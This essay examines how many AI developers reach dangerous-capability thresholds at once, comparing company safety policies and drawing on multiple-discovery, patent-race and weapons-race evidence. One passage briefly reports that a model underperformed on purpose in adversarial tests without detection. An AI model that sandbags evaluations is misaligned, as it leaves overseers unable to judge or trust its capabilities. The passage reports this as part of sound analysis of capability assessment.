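# How many AI developers reach each dangerous capability threshold at once, and what that means for coordination

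## What it means for several developers to reach a threshold at once

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, build the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the best known, and others in the United States and China are at the same level or not far behind. Their models can now do some dangerous things, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software or coaching a beginner through work on a biological weapon. When one developer's model gains such an ability, other developers' models may gain it weeks, months or years later.

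The number of developers that reach a threshold close together affects what caution can achieve. A developer with a long lead can stop to work on safeguards without a rival overtaking it. Two developers at the same level can bargain, since each can watch the other and offer restraint in exchange. Coordinating many developers is harder. One refusal can undo what all the others have agreed, so they need rules that bind everyone. Anthropic, itself a developer, writes in its voluntary safety rules, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that the overall risk depends on what many developers do and that no single one can guarantee it stays low.

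### Capability thresholds and the policies that set them

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government says a model needs stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and most of them contain such thresholds.

Under these policies, a developer whose model can do a certain thing must have a certain protection in place before going further. For example, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research centre GovAI, Anthropic's first policy in September 2023 paired levels of ability with numbered "AI Safety Levels", and the company promised to pause if it could not put the matching protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic has since dropped the fixed lists of protections for future models, and instead describes the argument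 for safety that a developer should be able to make. The policies began as voluntary documents, though lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability. A "High" model significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" model opens a new route with no ready precedent. Harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Safeguards must be in place before a High model is released and while a Critical model is still in development. For a Critical model, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

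Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a "critical capability level" as the minimal set of abilities a model needs to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. Before external release, a model at that level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Anthropic lists two sets of measures for each of its thresholds, one that it plans to take itself and a more ambitious one that it recommends to the whole industry.

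The definitions below were in force in late 2026. OpenAI's date from April 2025, Google DeepMind's from April 2026 and Anthropic's from July 2026. OpenAI announced in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it would revise its framework. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a new pair of models, still used the same three categories and two levels in November. A "zero-day" in the table is a software flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

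| | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Google DeepMind: critical level | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle without a human | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale (nuclear and radiological threats included) | Two thresholds: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of catastrophic potential; or substitutes for the rare specialists a well-funded team would need for a novel weapon |
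| Cyberattack | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits zero-days of all severities in many hardened critical systems without a human, or devises and executes novel attacks from a high-level goal alone | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | No separate threshold |
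| Automated AI research | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Two levels: has substantially accelerated AI progress; or can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at comparable cost | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress |

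Entries in the same row can mark quite different levels of capability. In *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critic compares OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speed-up with Anthropic's twofold one. A developer whose models tripled the pace of progress would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's Critical threshold, unless it had also built a superhuman research agent. A single threshold can also be read in different ways. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another critic objects that the High threshold for biology could mean helping one novice in ten thousand or helping all of them.

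Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold also takes judgement. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs test scores with all the other evidence, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Two equally capable models at different companies could therefore get different verdicts. The definitions can also change, as when Anthropic revised its automated-research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and its threshold for novel weapons between those two revisions.

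A model can also be at different capability levels in different domains. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship from November 2026, Critical for cyberattack but only High for biology and self-improvement. A developer therefore doesn't reach "the danger level" on a single date, and any count of developers past a threshold has to be made separately for each domain.

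The count also needs one standard for all developers, either one company's definition or a common outside test. Companies define their thresholds differently, so adding up their own announcements would combine different events. Anthropic, for example, has no cyberattack threshold in this policy, so it would never appear in a cyber count based on announcements, however capable its models were.

### Four dates that are easy to confuse

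A crossing is the moment a developer first has a model at or above a threshold. Its date matters most for counting and is the hardest to observe. Outsiders see only the later steps, in which the developer discovers the crossing by testing the model, announces it, and then releases the model.

OpenAI warned that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, confirmed that it had, and released the model on three different dates. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded "last night", after several days of testing, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the unreleased model. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, it stated that the model met the threshold. It released Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes access for a limited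 set of organisations first and for paying users over the following days.

That sequence doesn't show exactly when Astra crossed the threshold. Astra may have had the full ability for weeks before the August tests, or it may have acquired the last of it from further training during August. The September statement gives only a latest plausible date. Astra's crossing date is therefore uncertain by several weeks, which makes it hard to tell whether a rival was one month behind or two.

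A model could be over a threshold on the day of its release without anyone knowing until later. OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and techniques may eventually draw more out of it. Models may also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes adversarial tests in which Astra was able to do this without detection.

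Developers sometimes act before they are sure, so a company may also announce that it is treating a model as dangerous before the model fully meets that description. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to give itself warning, and OpenAI's August notice was a similar precaution.

A developer may not disclose that it has reached a threshold until some time after it knows. For some of the gravest risks from models used inside the company, Anthropic allows itself up to 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that a model significantly exceeds earlier ones. Release takes even longer. SecureBio (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* that its outside testers received that model on 26 October, 22 days before the public did, and the developer must have had it for longer.

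Whether the date of first internal use or the date of release matters depends on the danger. An outsider who wants help with a pathogen must wait for the model's release or steal it. Automated AI research can begin as soon as a developer uses a model internally, and OpenAI's staff had access to Astra as a coding agent before the public did. Google DeepMind therefore extends its safeguards for research automation to high-risk internal use, while its deployment safeguards against misuse apply to external release.

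People can use a closed model only through its developer, which can monitor them, refuse requests and fix faults. For instance, SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with its outer filters off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every one. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Google DeepMind warns that releasing weights may let people remove the safeguards the developer trained in. The developer also can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. A developer that releases an open-weight model past a threshold adds only one to the count of developers, but gives the capability to an unknown number of other people.

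### Lag, window and cluster size

Three terms turn crossings into a count. A developer's lag is the time between the first developer's crossing and its own crossing of the same threshold, so the first developer's lag is zero. The window is the period after the first crossing within which later crossings count. The cluster size is the number of developers, the first included, that cross within the window:

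N(w) = the number of developers whose lag is w or less.

Take five invented developers, with lags of 0, 1, 4, 7 and 14 months.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 1 January | 1 February | 1 May | 1 August | 1 March, next year |
| Lag in months | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| Apparent lag if A announces three months late | 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 13 |

With a three-month window, the cluster size is 2, because only A and B have crossed the threshold. A six-month window adds C, for a size of 3, and a twelve-month window adds D, for a size of 4. None of these counts includes E, although it has the ability two months after the longest window closes.

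Which of these numbers to use depends on the action under discussion, because the window should be roughly as long as that action would take. If A needs six weeks to finish a safeguard, only B will reach the threshold in that time, but if A needs six months, both B and C will. Using several windows also shows some of the spacing between developers that a single figure hides, since a cluster of three at six months could also mean that all three crossed in the same week.

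A twelve-month cluster size also cannot be final until twelve months after the first developer crosses the threshold. If the first crossing took place in August 2026, the number of developers known to have crossed is a minimum until August 2027.

The last row of the table uses announcement dates instead of crossing dates. Suppose A doesn't announce until 1 April, while the other four announce as soon as they cross. B now looks like the leader, and A looks like a follower two months behind. The cluster size appears to be 3 instead of 2 at three months, and 4 instead of 3 at six months, although the models are the same. The twelve-month count is still 4. Uncertainty of a few weeks or months in the dates can determine a count over a short window, but it usually has much less effect on a count over a year.

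## How often scientists make the same discovery independently

The record of AI developers crossing capability thresholds covers only a few years. Historians and sociologists of science have spent much longer studying a similar event, in which two or more people independently make the same discovery. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1963) called such a discovery a "multiple". A discovery that only one person or team makes is a "singleton".

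A multiple discovery resembles a cluster of AI developers reaching the same capability threshold, except that the classic counts of multiple discoveries set no limit on the time between discoveries. Merton included scientists who found something years after someone else, as long as they did not know of the earlier work.

### Lists of famous cases

Standard examples of independent discoveries include calculus, by Newton and Leibniz, and natural selection, by Darwin and Wallace. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the best-known early list of such discoveries in 1922. According to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*, the list had 148 cases, and most of the matching discoveries came within the same decade. A decade is a long gap by the standards of AI, since OpenAI released its first GPT model only in 2018.

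Merton's 1961 count covered 264 multiples. Two people or groups made the discovery in 179 of them (doublets), three in 51 (triplets), and four or more in the remaining 34.

Such cases led Merton to hypothesise that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", and that singletons are the cases that need a special explanation (from a passage in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton argued in part that scientists worry so much about being first because they expect others to make the same discovery. On this view, a singleton is usually a discovery that others would have made if someone had not succeeded early. Merton also pointed to the chemist Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other people made them again.

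The lists can't show whether Merton was right. The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that they prove only that multiples happen. The compilers looked for multiples and made no matching list of singletons, so the lists don't show what share of discoveries are multiples.

### Estimating the missing singletons

In the early 1960s the historian Derek de Solla Price suggested a way to fill the gap. Imagine 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach up and grab one at random. Some apples end up with one hand on them, some with several and some with none. The number of hands on each apple very nearly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting independent events that are each unlikely. If λ is the average number of people who make a given discovery, the probability that exactly k people make it is

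P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

With an average of one hand per apple (λ = 1), 368 apples get no hands, 368 get one, and 264 get two or more. The last figure equals Merton's total, but Price was free to choose how many apples the tree had.

Merton's counts also give a value for λ. The formula predicts λ/3 triplets for every doublet, so his 51 triplets and 179 doublets give λ = 3 × 51/179, or about 0.85. It also predicts 2/λ singletons for every doublet, which implies that about 420 singletons are missing from his list. Merton's 264 multiples would then make up a little under two fifths of about 684 discoveries.

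The same λ implies that 43% of the discoveries within reach go unmade. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who developed the model further, saw its fit to the data as evidence that discoveries depend on chance rather than being inevitable. If chance determines how many people make each discovery, one that two people made could easily have been missed by everyone.

This estimate depends heavily on how complete the list is. A compiler is more likely to overlook a discovery that two people made than one that three people made. If Merton missed half of all doublets and no triplets, the true λ would be about 0.43, there would be about 1,700 singletons, and multiples would make up only about a fifth of all discoveries.

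The larger groups are a better test of the model because this calculation of λ doesn't use them. The formula predicts about 13 groups of four or more, but Merton's list has 34.

### Disputes over sameness and independence

Some critics doubted that the listed cases were independent discoveries of the same thing. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected that compilers grouped different inventions under one general name. Two engineers who each built "the steam turbine", for example, may have built quite different machines. Another economist, Don Patinkin, proposed counting a person as a discoverer only if the discovery was the central message of their work. Under that rule, an economist who mentioned part of Keynes's theory in passing would not be its co-discoverer.

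*Re-inventing Willis*, a history of several mathematical models that scientists kept reinventing, counts a rediscovery only when someone reached the same result in the same way. Even under this strict rule, almost everything in its table has more than one discoverer. The branching process, a model of how family lines grow or die out, has seven entries spread over about a century. But the second entry comes more than 25 years after the first, so a count that starts with the first and covers even twenty years would include no others.

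The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner raised a different problem in 1983. The Poisson formula assumes that one person's success has no effect on anyone else's chances. In practice, once news of a discovery spreads, other scientists usually stop looking for it.

Simonton responded in 1986 with six computer simulations. All of them started from the same chance mechanism, and he added complications such as scientists hearing of one another's successes and failures, or chances of success that varied. Every version produced the same distribution of doublets, triplets and larger groups, but the number of discoveries that nobody made differed between versions. The results therefore support the Poisson pattern, but nobody can tell from the pattern which mechanism produced it, and the figure of 43% for unmade discoveries depends on which mechanism one assumes.

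Communication can also create multiples, because people who read the same work are more likely to see the same next step. Clancy describes research on the First World War, when enemy countries' scientific journals arrived more than a year late and the share of citations to the other side's work fell by 85%. Scientists on the two sides worked on increasingly different topics as the war went on. During the Cold War, American mathematicians did not learn of some Soviet results for decades, and did not find them independently. Equally talented scientists with separate sources of information may therefore make different discoveries.

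### Samples that include ordinary research

Studies that start with ordinary research find far fewer cases of scientists independently making the same discovery. Clancy's review puts the rate at roughly 2 to 3% for scientific papers, though some methods give much lower figures.

One of the estimates behind that range comes from sociologist Warren Hagstrom's 1966 survey of 1,947 academics. Of those who replied, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. Clancy assumes that people were on average halfway through their projects, which implies that rivals beat researchers to about 2.5% of results. The risk adds up over a career, and 63% of respondents said they had been beaten to a result at least once.

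A study of evolutionary medicine looked instead at new technical words that caught on. Of 3,488 such words from 2007 to 2011, 5.6% entered the field in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks this overstates the rate of independent discovery, because the same author could have written several of the papers that introduced a word, and again suggests 2 to 3%.

The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better data, from structural biology. Researchers who work out a protein's three-dimensional shape normally submit it to the Protein Data Bank, a shared archive that usually keeps submissions confidential until publication. The archive therefore records finished work by teams that did not yet know a rival had the same result, and it covers almost the whole field. According to Clancy, Hill and Stein found that 2.9% of proteins in submissions from 1999 to 2017 involved more than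 one independent discovery.

They also measured how much a team lost by coming second. Most of the beaten teams still published, and their papers received about 20% fewer citations than the winners' papers. Scientists had expected a much larger penalty. The loss grew with the gap between the two publications. These results apply to teams that had finished their work before learning of the rival, and a team that started after the first result came out would probably fare worse.

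The management scholar Michaël Bikard searched for "idea twins", pairs of papers that other authors repeatedly cite together inside the same brackets. He found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. The twins tend to have similar wording and to be published close together, often back to back in the same journal.

Dividing pairs by papers gives only about 0.04%, but most papers could not have been detected as twins. Each twin needed at least five citations, and Bikard's algorithm needed the full text of at least three papers that cited both. If only one paper in fifty met these conditions, the rate would be close to 2%. His collection is therefore more useful for studying what twins are like than for estimating how common they are.

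### How large the groups become

Even when multiples are rare, the groups that do occur can be large. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) compared group sizes in four collections: Merton's 264 multiples, 1,434 that Simonton gathered over a decade, 880 from the Protein Data Bank, and 624 among breakthrough papers published between 1900 and 2020. In all four, large groups were more common than the Poisson formula predicts.

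To find the breakthrough papers, Li and colleagues selected 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced the older work they drew on. A paper displaces its predecessor when later authors cite the new paper and no longer cite the old one. If two papers displaced the same predecessor, the researchers treated them as versions of the same discovery. Their examples include two 1953 papers on the double helix of DNA, one by Watson and Crick and one by Franklin and Gosling, which both replaced an incorrect three-stranded model.

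This is a loose test of whether two discoveries are the same, because two papers could displace the same predecessor decades apart or with quite different ideas. The discoverers may not have been independent either. Watson and Crick had seen X-ray results from Franklin's laboratory before the two papers appeared in the same issue of *Nature*. The long tail is harder to dismiss, because it also appears in the protein data, where the researchers matched discoveries by measured similarity.

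Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs come from several independent discoverers rather than one, and are therefore inevitable under the right conditions. A long tail in the distribution of group sizes can't establish that, because it doesn't show what share of breakthroughs had only one discoverer.

A simple explanation for the tail is that scientists crowd around certain problems. Suppose there are 1,000 problems, of which 900 have an average of 0.1 discoverers each and 100 have an average of 4. The overall average is 0.49. A Poisson formula using only that average predicts fewer than two problems with four or more discoverers. Applying the formula to each group separately predicts about 57, nearly all of them among the 100 popular problems.

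Hill and Stein found this kind of crowding in their data. They predicted how many citations each protein would bring, using only facts known before work on it began, such as whether the protein occurs in humans. Proteins with more predicted citations attracted more teams. The most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

### Why the estimates differ, and where AI fits

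Much of the difference between 3% and nearly 40% comes from how many people succeed at each problem. The table applies the Poisson formula to four averages of that number. The lowest roughly matches Hill and Stein's rate for proteins, and the next roughly matches Merton's list. The other two are illustrations.

| Average number of finders (λ) | Discoveries that nobody makes | Of those made, share with two or more finders | Of those made, share with four or more finders |
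|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 3% | Almost none |
| 0.85 | 43% | 37% | 2% |
| 2 | 14% | 69% | 17% |
| 4 | 2% | 93% | 58% |

Merton's list gives a higher figure partly because its compilers looked for multiple discoveries and found the memorable ones. But important problems also attract more people. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins with more than one discoverer averaged 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is fairly common when people can see beforehand that an idea will matter, and rare otherwise.

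Merton himself noted that historians know who made a discovery but rarely know how many others worked on the same problem and failed. He therefore thought discoveries were inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had identified well. He warned that if funders supported only one team on a problem, a solution might no longer be inevitable.

Several features of frontier AI put it near the high end of these estimates. Developers can see the value of better coding and research abilities in advance, and they compete openly to build them. Many dangerous abilities come with the useful ones. For example, a model that is very good at finding faults in software can help repair a system or break into it.

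Schmookler's objection also matters less here, because two developers that reach a capability threshold by different methods have both crossed it, and a safety policy has to cover both.

A rival's success also gives an AI developer less reason to stop than it gives a scientist. A scientist gains little by starting work on a result that someone else has already published, but a developer whose competitor has a better model still needs one of its own to sell, and may work harder to get it. Hill and Stein found a modest penalty for coming second, which shows that finishing second can be worthwhile even in science, where credit is supposed to go to whoever comes first.

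The Poisson formula also fits AI poorly, because it describes many people who each have a small chance of success, while frontier AI has few developers who each have a large chance. Suppose five developers each have an independent 80% chance of crossing a threshold within some period. On average four will cross it, and the probability that at least two do is 99%, compared with 91% under a Poisson distribution with the same average. The probability that at least four cross it is 74%, compared with 57% under the Poisson distribution.

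It is doubtful that AI developers make discoveries independently, since they share chips, published methods and staff, and may therefore succeed or fail together. There are also few of them. With five competitors, at most five can reach a threshold at once, however long the tail of the distribution is for scientific discoveries. One developer could also hold a lead through a method that it keeps secret, much as Soviet mathematicians stayed ahead in some fields while little news of their work reached the West.

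The evidence from science is weakest on timing. For an ordinary paper, Clancy assumes a 2 to 3% yearly chance that someone else will publish the same idea, which leaves a 54 to 67% chance that nobody does so in twenty years. For an important idea, he uses 10% a year as an illustration, which lowers the chance to 12%. Even at that rate, the chance of a second discovery within three months is under 3%. The yearly chance would have to be about 94% for the three-month chance to reach 50%.

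## How close the runners finish in races for inventions and weapons

Patents and weapons programmes are better evidence than the history of science, which has few exact dates and includes many discoveries that nobody was racing to make. A patent application carries a filing date, other countries can usually detect a nuclear test or a satellite, and the people involved often knew they had rivals.

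Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for the telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876, Bell a few hours before Gray. Economists call such a contest a patent race, in which several firms pursue the same invention and the first to finish takes most of the reward.

### Famous inventions

The legal scholar Mark Lemley (2011) reviewed the histories of 33 inventions in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* and concluded that two or more independent teams produce almost all significant new technologies at about the same time. Among his examples are the integrated circuit, which Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce invented at rival companies within a few months of each other, and the human genome, which a public project and a private company published within two months of each other in 2001, though each knew about the other's work.

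Most of the exceptions he found were accidents, such as the mould that led Alexander Fleming to penicillin. The main deliberate one was the photocopier, which Chester Carlson invented decades before anyone else developed a similar technology.

Lemley's general claim rests partly on Ogburn and Thomas's old list of inventions that more than one person made independently. The list leaves out inventions that only one person made. Lemley selected his own 33 cases, which are all famous inventions. He also counts inventions that many people improved step by step, so some of his cases involve long gaps between inventors.

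John Howells and Ron Katznelson checked four of the 33 cases and found fault with all of them. In a 2011 summary on the patent-law site IPWatchdog, they objected that someone working "along similar lines" to James Watt had not necessarily invented Watt's steam engine. They also denied that anyone had matched Edison's light bulb. By their account, the lamps of his American rivals William Sawyer and Albon Man burned for only a few hours, while Edison's invention led to lamps that lasted a hundred times longer.

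In *Lemley Responds* (2011), Lemley answered that his critics had ignored Joseph Swan's competing bulb and had not addressed 29 cases. Another legal scholar, Lea Shaver, agreed with him about the light bulb. She argues, in a passage quoted in IPBiz's *More on the Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2016), that the patent claims and court opinions Howells and Katznelson relied on are poor evidence of who did what.

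Part of this disagreement is about where to put the threshold. Before Edison, several people had made an electric lamp that lit up, but far fewer had made one that lasted long enough to sell. Similarly, the number of AI developers past a threshold depends on whether the threshold is a first success or reliable performance.

### US patent records

Howells and Katznelson thought official disputes between applicants settled the matter. Until March 2013, US law gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office could open an "interference" to decide who had invented it first. Clancy cites a count of 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014 and compares it with about 6.3 million successful applications, which gives a rate of 0.02%.

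That rate greatly understates simultaneous invention, because most ties never became disputes. An interference typically cost more than $650,000 in legal fees (Thompson and Kuhn, 2017, *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*), and many second applicants gave up the contested claims.

Thompson and Kuhn detected those ties by looking for rejected patent claims. The US patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months, so two companies can apply for the same thing without knowing it. The examiner of the later application rejects any claim that the earlier one already covers. The researchers searched for such rejections in more than four million examiners' documents, covering patents issued from 1998 to early 2012. They called two applications "patent twins" if an examiner had rejected claims in one because of the other and the companies had filed within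 18 months of each other.

By this definition, 10 to 11% of patents were in a race. The share for 2005 was 15.7% in computing and 13% in communications, but only 4.9% in biotechnology. If every race involves two patents, 10 to 11% of patents corresponds to 5 or 6% of inventions.

The innovation scholar Matt Marx (2019), in *Comments on Ganglmar/Reimers, Kuhn/Thompson*, thought this was a lot of twins. He asked how many claims had to overlap before two applications counted as twins, and suggested checking by hand for false matches. Twins can be quite different inventions. In one of Thompson and Kuhn's examples, two makers of heart devices applied eight months apart for patents on techniques to identify cardiac events. The examiner refused some of the later company's claims, but both companies got patents. Two thirds of the losers in Thompson and Kuhn's data still received a patent, with a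 narrower scope.

Clancy used a different set of rejections to estimate how often someone later reinvents a patented invention. Of 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007, about 14% led an examiner to reject, for lack of novelty, an application filed between 2008 and 2017. Many of those applicants could still get a patent by narrowing their claims. In a separate sample, examiners rejected 56% of applications for lack of novelty at some point, and 32% of applications never became patents. If all of those failures were due to lack of novelty, then 57% (32/56) of the applications rejected for lack of novelty never became patents. Multiplying 14% by 57% gives an estimated reinvention rate of 8% per decade.

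Clancy does not put much weight on this number. It may include people who copied a patent and tried to get their version past the examiner, and it leaves out people who searched the records, found the patent and gave up. We can also learn almost nothing from it about close finishes, because Clancy's later applicants filed after the earlier patent was granted. That typically takes about three years from the application, so most of them were years behind.

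### A count of major inventions

In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), the writer Brian Potter took about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 in Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and looked for other people who had tried to make each one. He chose the inventions before checking whether they were multiples, which avoided the main fault of the older lists.

Potter used three definitions of a multiple. The loosest counts a written description if it included a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. The middle one requires a serious attempt to build the invention, even if it failed. The strictest requires at least two versions that worked or nearly worked. Of the 190 inventions, 105 (55%) met at least one definition, and 72 (38%) met the strictest. The rate varied little from 1800 to 1970 or across fields such as chemistry and electronics.

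Potter's count sets no limit on the time between inventions. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld described a transistor in a 1926 patent, 22 years before Bell Labs applied to patent its own, and Potter counts that as a multiple under his loosest definition. He also made many judgement calls about whether inventors had worked independently, and he kept some cases in which one may have heard of another's work.

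| Evidence | Sample | What counts as a match | Maximum gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference decisions | 1,329 decisions, against 6.3 million patent applications | Two applicants dispute who invented something first | None | 0.02% of applications |
| Thompson and Kuhn | US patents issued 1998–2012 | An examiner rejects claims because an earlier application covers them | 18 months | 10–11% of patents |
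| Clancy | 1.4 million US patents issued 1999–2007 | A later application fails because of the patent | Roughly a decade | Up to 8% of patents |
| Potter | About 190 major inventions, 1800–1970 | Two or more versions work or nearly work | None | 38% of inventions |

Potter's rate is much higher than the others mainly because he studied important inventions, which also makes his sample the closest to frontier AI. But only Thompson and Kuhn limit the gap between finishers to less than several years, and even their 18-month limit is too long to inform a decision about a three-month pause.

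### A race in which everyone has a constant chance

Economic models of patent races can give more exact predictions about timing. The economists Glenn Loury (1979) and Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980) developed the standard one. In it, each firm's research spending gives it a certain chance of success per month, and that chance stays the same however long the firm has worked. A firm that has tried for two years is therefore no closer to success than one that began yesterday.

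Loury assumed that firms commit their money at the start, and found that each firm spends less as the number of rivals grows. Lee and Wilde assumed that firms keep spending until one of them wins, and found that each firm spends more as the number of rivals grows. In both models, the first success comes sooner when there are more firms.

Suppose there are n firms, and each succeeds at a rate of h per month. On average,

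time to the first success = 1 / (n × h)

further time to the second = 1 / ((n − 1) × h)

The second formula has n − 1 because one firm has finished and the others are still trying. The probability that at least one of them succeeds within w months of the first is

1 − e^(−(n − 1) × h × w)

With five firms that would each take 24 months on average, h is 1/24 per month. On average, the first success comes after 4.8 months and the second 6 months later. There is a 39% chance that a rival follows the first success within three months, a 63% chance within six and an 86% chance within twelve. The average cluster size is about 1.5 for a three-month window and 2.6 for a twelve-month window.

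These results depend heavily on the number of firms and how fast they work. With two firms instead of five, the chance that the other follows within three months is 12%. With ten firms, the chance that at least one other follows in that time is 68%. With five firms that each take 12 months on average instead of 24, that chance is 63%.

The original models end when the first firm succeeds, because it gets the patent. Calculating when a second firm would succeed requires assuming that the losers continue at the same rate. That assumption is poor for many patent races but reasonable for AI developers.

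The model of five equal firms also fits the typical patent poorly. With the numbers above, a second firm would finish within 18 months of the first 95% of the time. Judging from Thompson and Kuhn's data, this happens for only 5 or 6% of inventions, which in the constant-rate model means the second finisher arrives an average of about 25 years after the first. Most patented inventions seem to have few serious competitors, or competitors who stop before finishing.

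### Followers who quit and followers who overtake

In another group of models, progress is steady and visible. Say two identical firms each need 24 months to finish an invention, and one started a week earlier. If the follower speeds up, the leader can speed up too. The follower can see that it will lose, and second place pays nothing, so it quits immediately. The leader can then slow down to the cheapest pace. Economists call this pre-emption. Only one firm finishes, so the cluster size is one over any window, even though the firms started only a week apart.

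Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole (1983) worked out when a follower would stay in the race. As Thompson and Kuhn summarise their result, if the work has several stages and luck affects each one, a follower can overtake, or "leapfrog", the leader, and it will keep trying if the prize is large enough. Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1985) showed that a firm can come from behind even without luck. In their model, the outcome also depends on how much each firm values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it works.

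If followers stay in the race, steady progress can make the whole field finish much closer together than the constant-rate model predicts. A firm that must complete many steps is unlikely to finish in its first month or to take five years. Suppose the five firms still average 24 months, but their times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 months. The table gives the average finishing month for each place.

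| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant chance of success | 4.8 | 10.8 | 18.8 | 30.8 | 54.8 |
| Steady progress, nobody quits | 17 | 21 | 24 | 27 | 31 |
| Pre-emption | Whenever the leader chooses | Never | Never | Never | Never |

The leader's average advantage is 6 months in the constant-chance race and 4 months in the steady one. The gap between first and last is 50 months in the constant-chance race and 14 months in the steady one. A developer that wants time for a short safety test might therefore find the two races similar, but a regulator who wants to know how many developers will cross the threshold within a year or so would find them very different.

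Thompson and Kuhn's results count against the simplest pre-emption models, because many losing firms stayed in the race long enough to file an application. But they can't tell how many companies quit early, since those companies would have filed nothing. Earlier evidence is thin. They cite one study of the disk-drive industry that supported a particular race model, and a laboratory experiment with 36 people that gave limited support to Harris and Vickers.

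Pre-emption requires a follower to know that it is behind and to gain little from finishing second. AI developers can see one another's released models but not their unreleased ones, and second place can be profitable, so a follower is less likely to quit. A developer might reconsider staying in the race if it believed that the first company to automate AI research would leave everyone else permanently behind, though the same belief could also make it try harder.

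### Bombs, satellites and missiles

Governments have raced with larger budgets and more dangerous results. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed the years in which countries acquired several strategic technologies, to see how big a lead the first project to build a superintelligent machine might have. These are his dates for five countries, with the gap between the first two to acquire each technology.

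| | United States | Soviet Union | United Kingdom | France | China | Gap between first and second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 | 4 years 1 month |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 | 9 months |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 1971 | 1965 | 1970 | 4 months |
| Long-range missile | 1959 | 1960 | 1968 | 1985 | 1971 | About a year |

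Over three months, the cluster size is one in every row. Over six months it is two for satellites, and over twelve months it is also two for the fusion bomb and perhaps for missiles. No third country arrived within four years of the first. In the five-firm examples, by contrast, a third firm arrives within 7 to 14 months of the first on average.

Some of these gaps depend on what counts as finishing. The Soviet test of August 1953 got part of its energy from fusion, but it did not use the more powerful two-stage design that the United States had tested nine months earlier. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage bomb in November 1955, three years after the United States. For missiles, even the order depends on the definition. Bostrom's dates, which match the years the missiles entered service, put the United States first. But the Soviet Union flew a missile over intercontinental range in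 August 1957, 15 months before the United States did.

The Soviet Union had a small atomic programme during the war but made the bomb a top priority only after the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. Much of the four-year gap between the two countries' first fission bombs is therefore the time a determined follower needed after the leader had finished.

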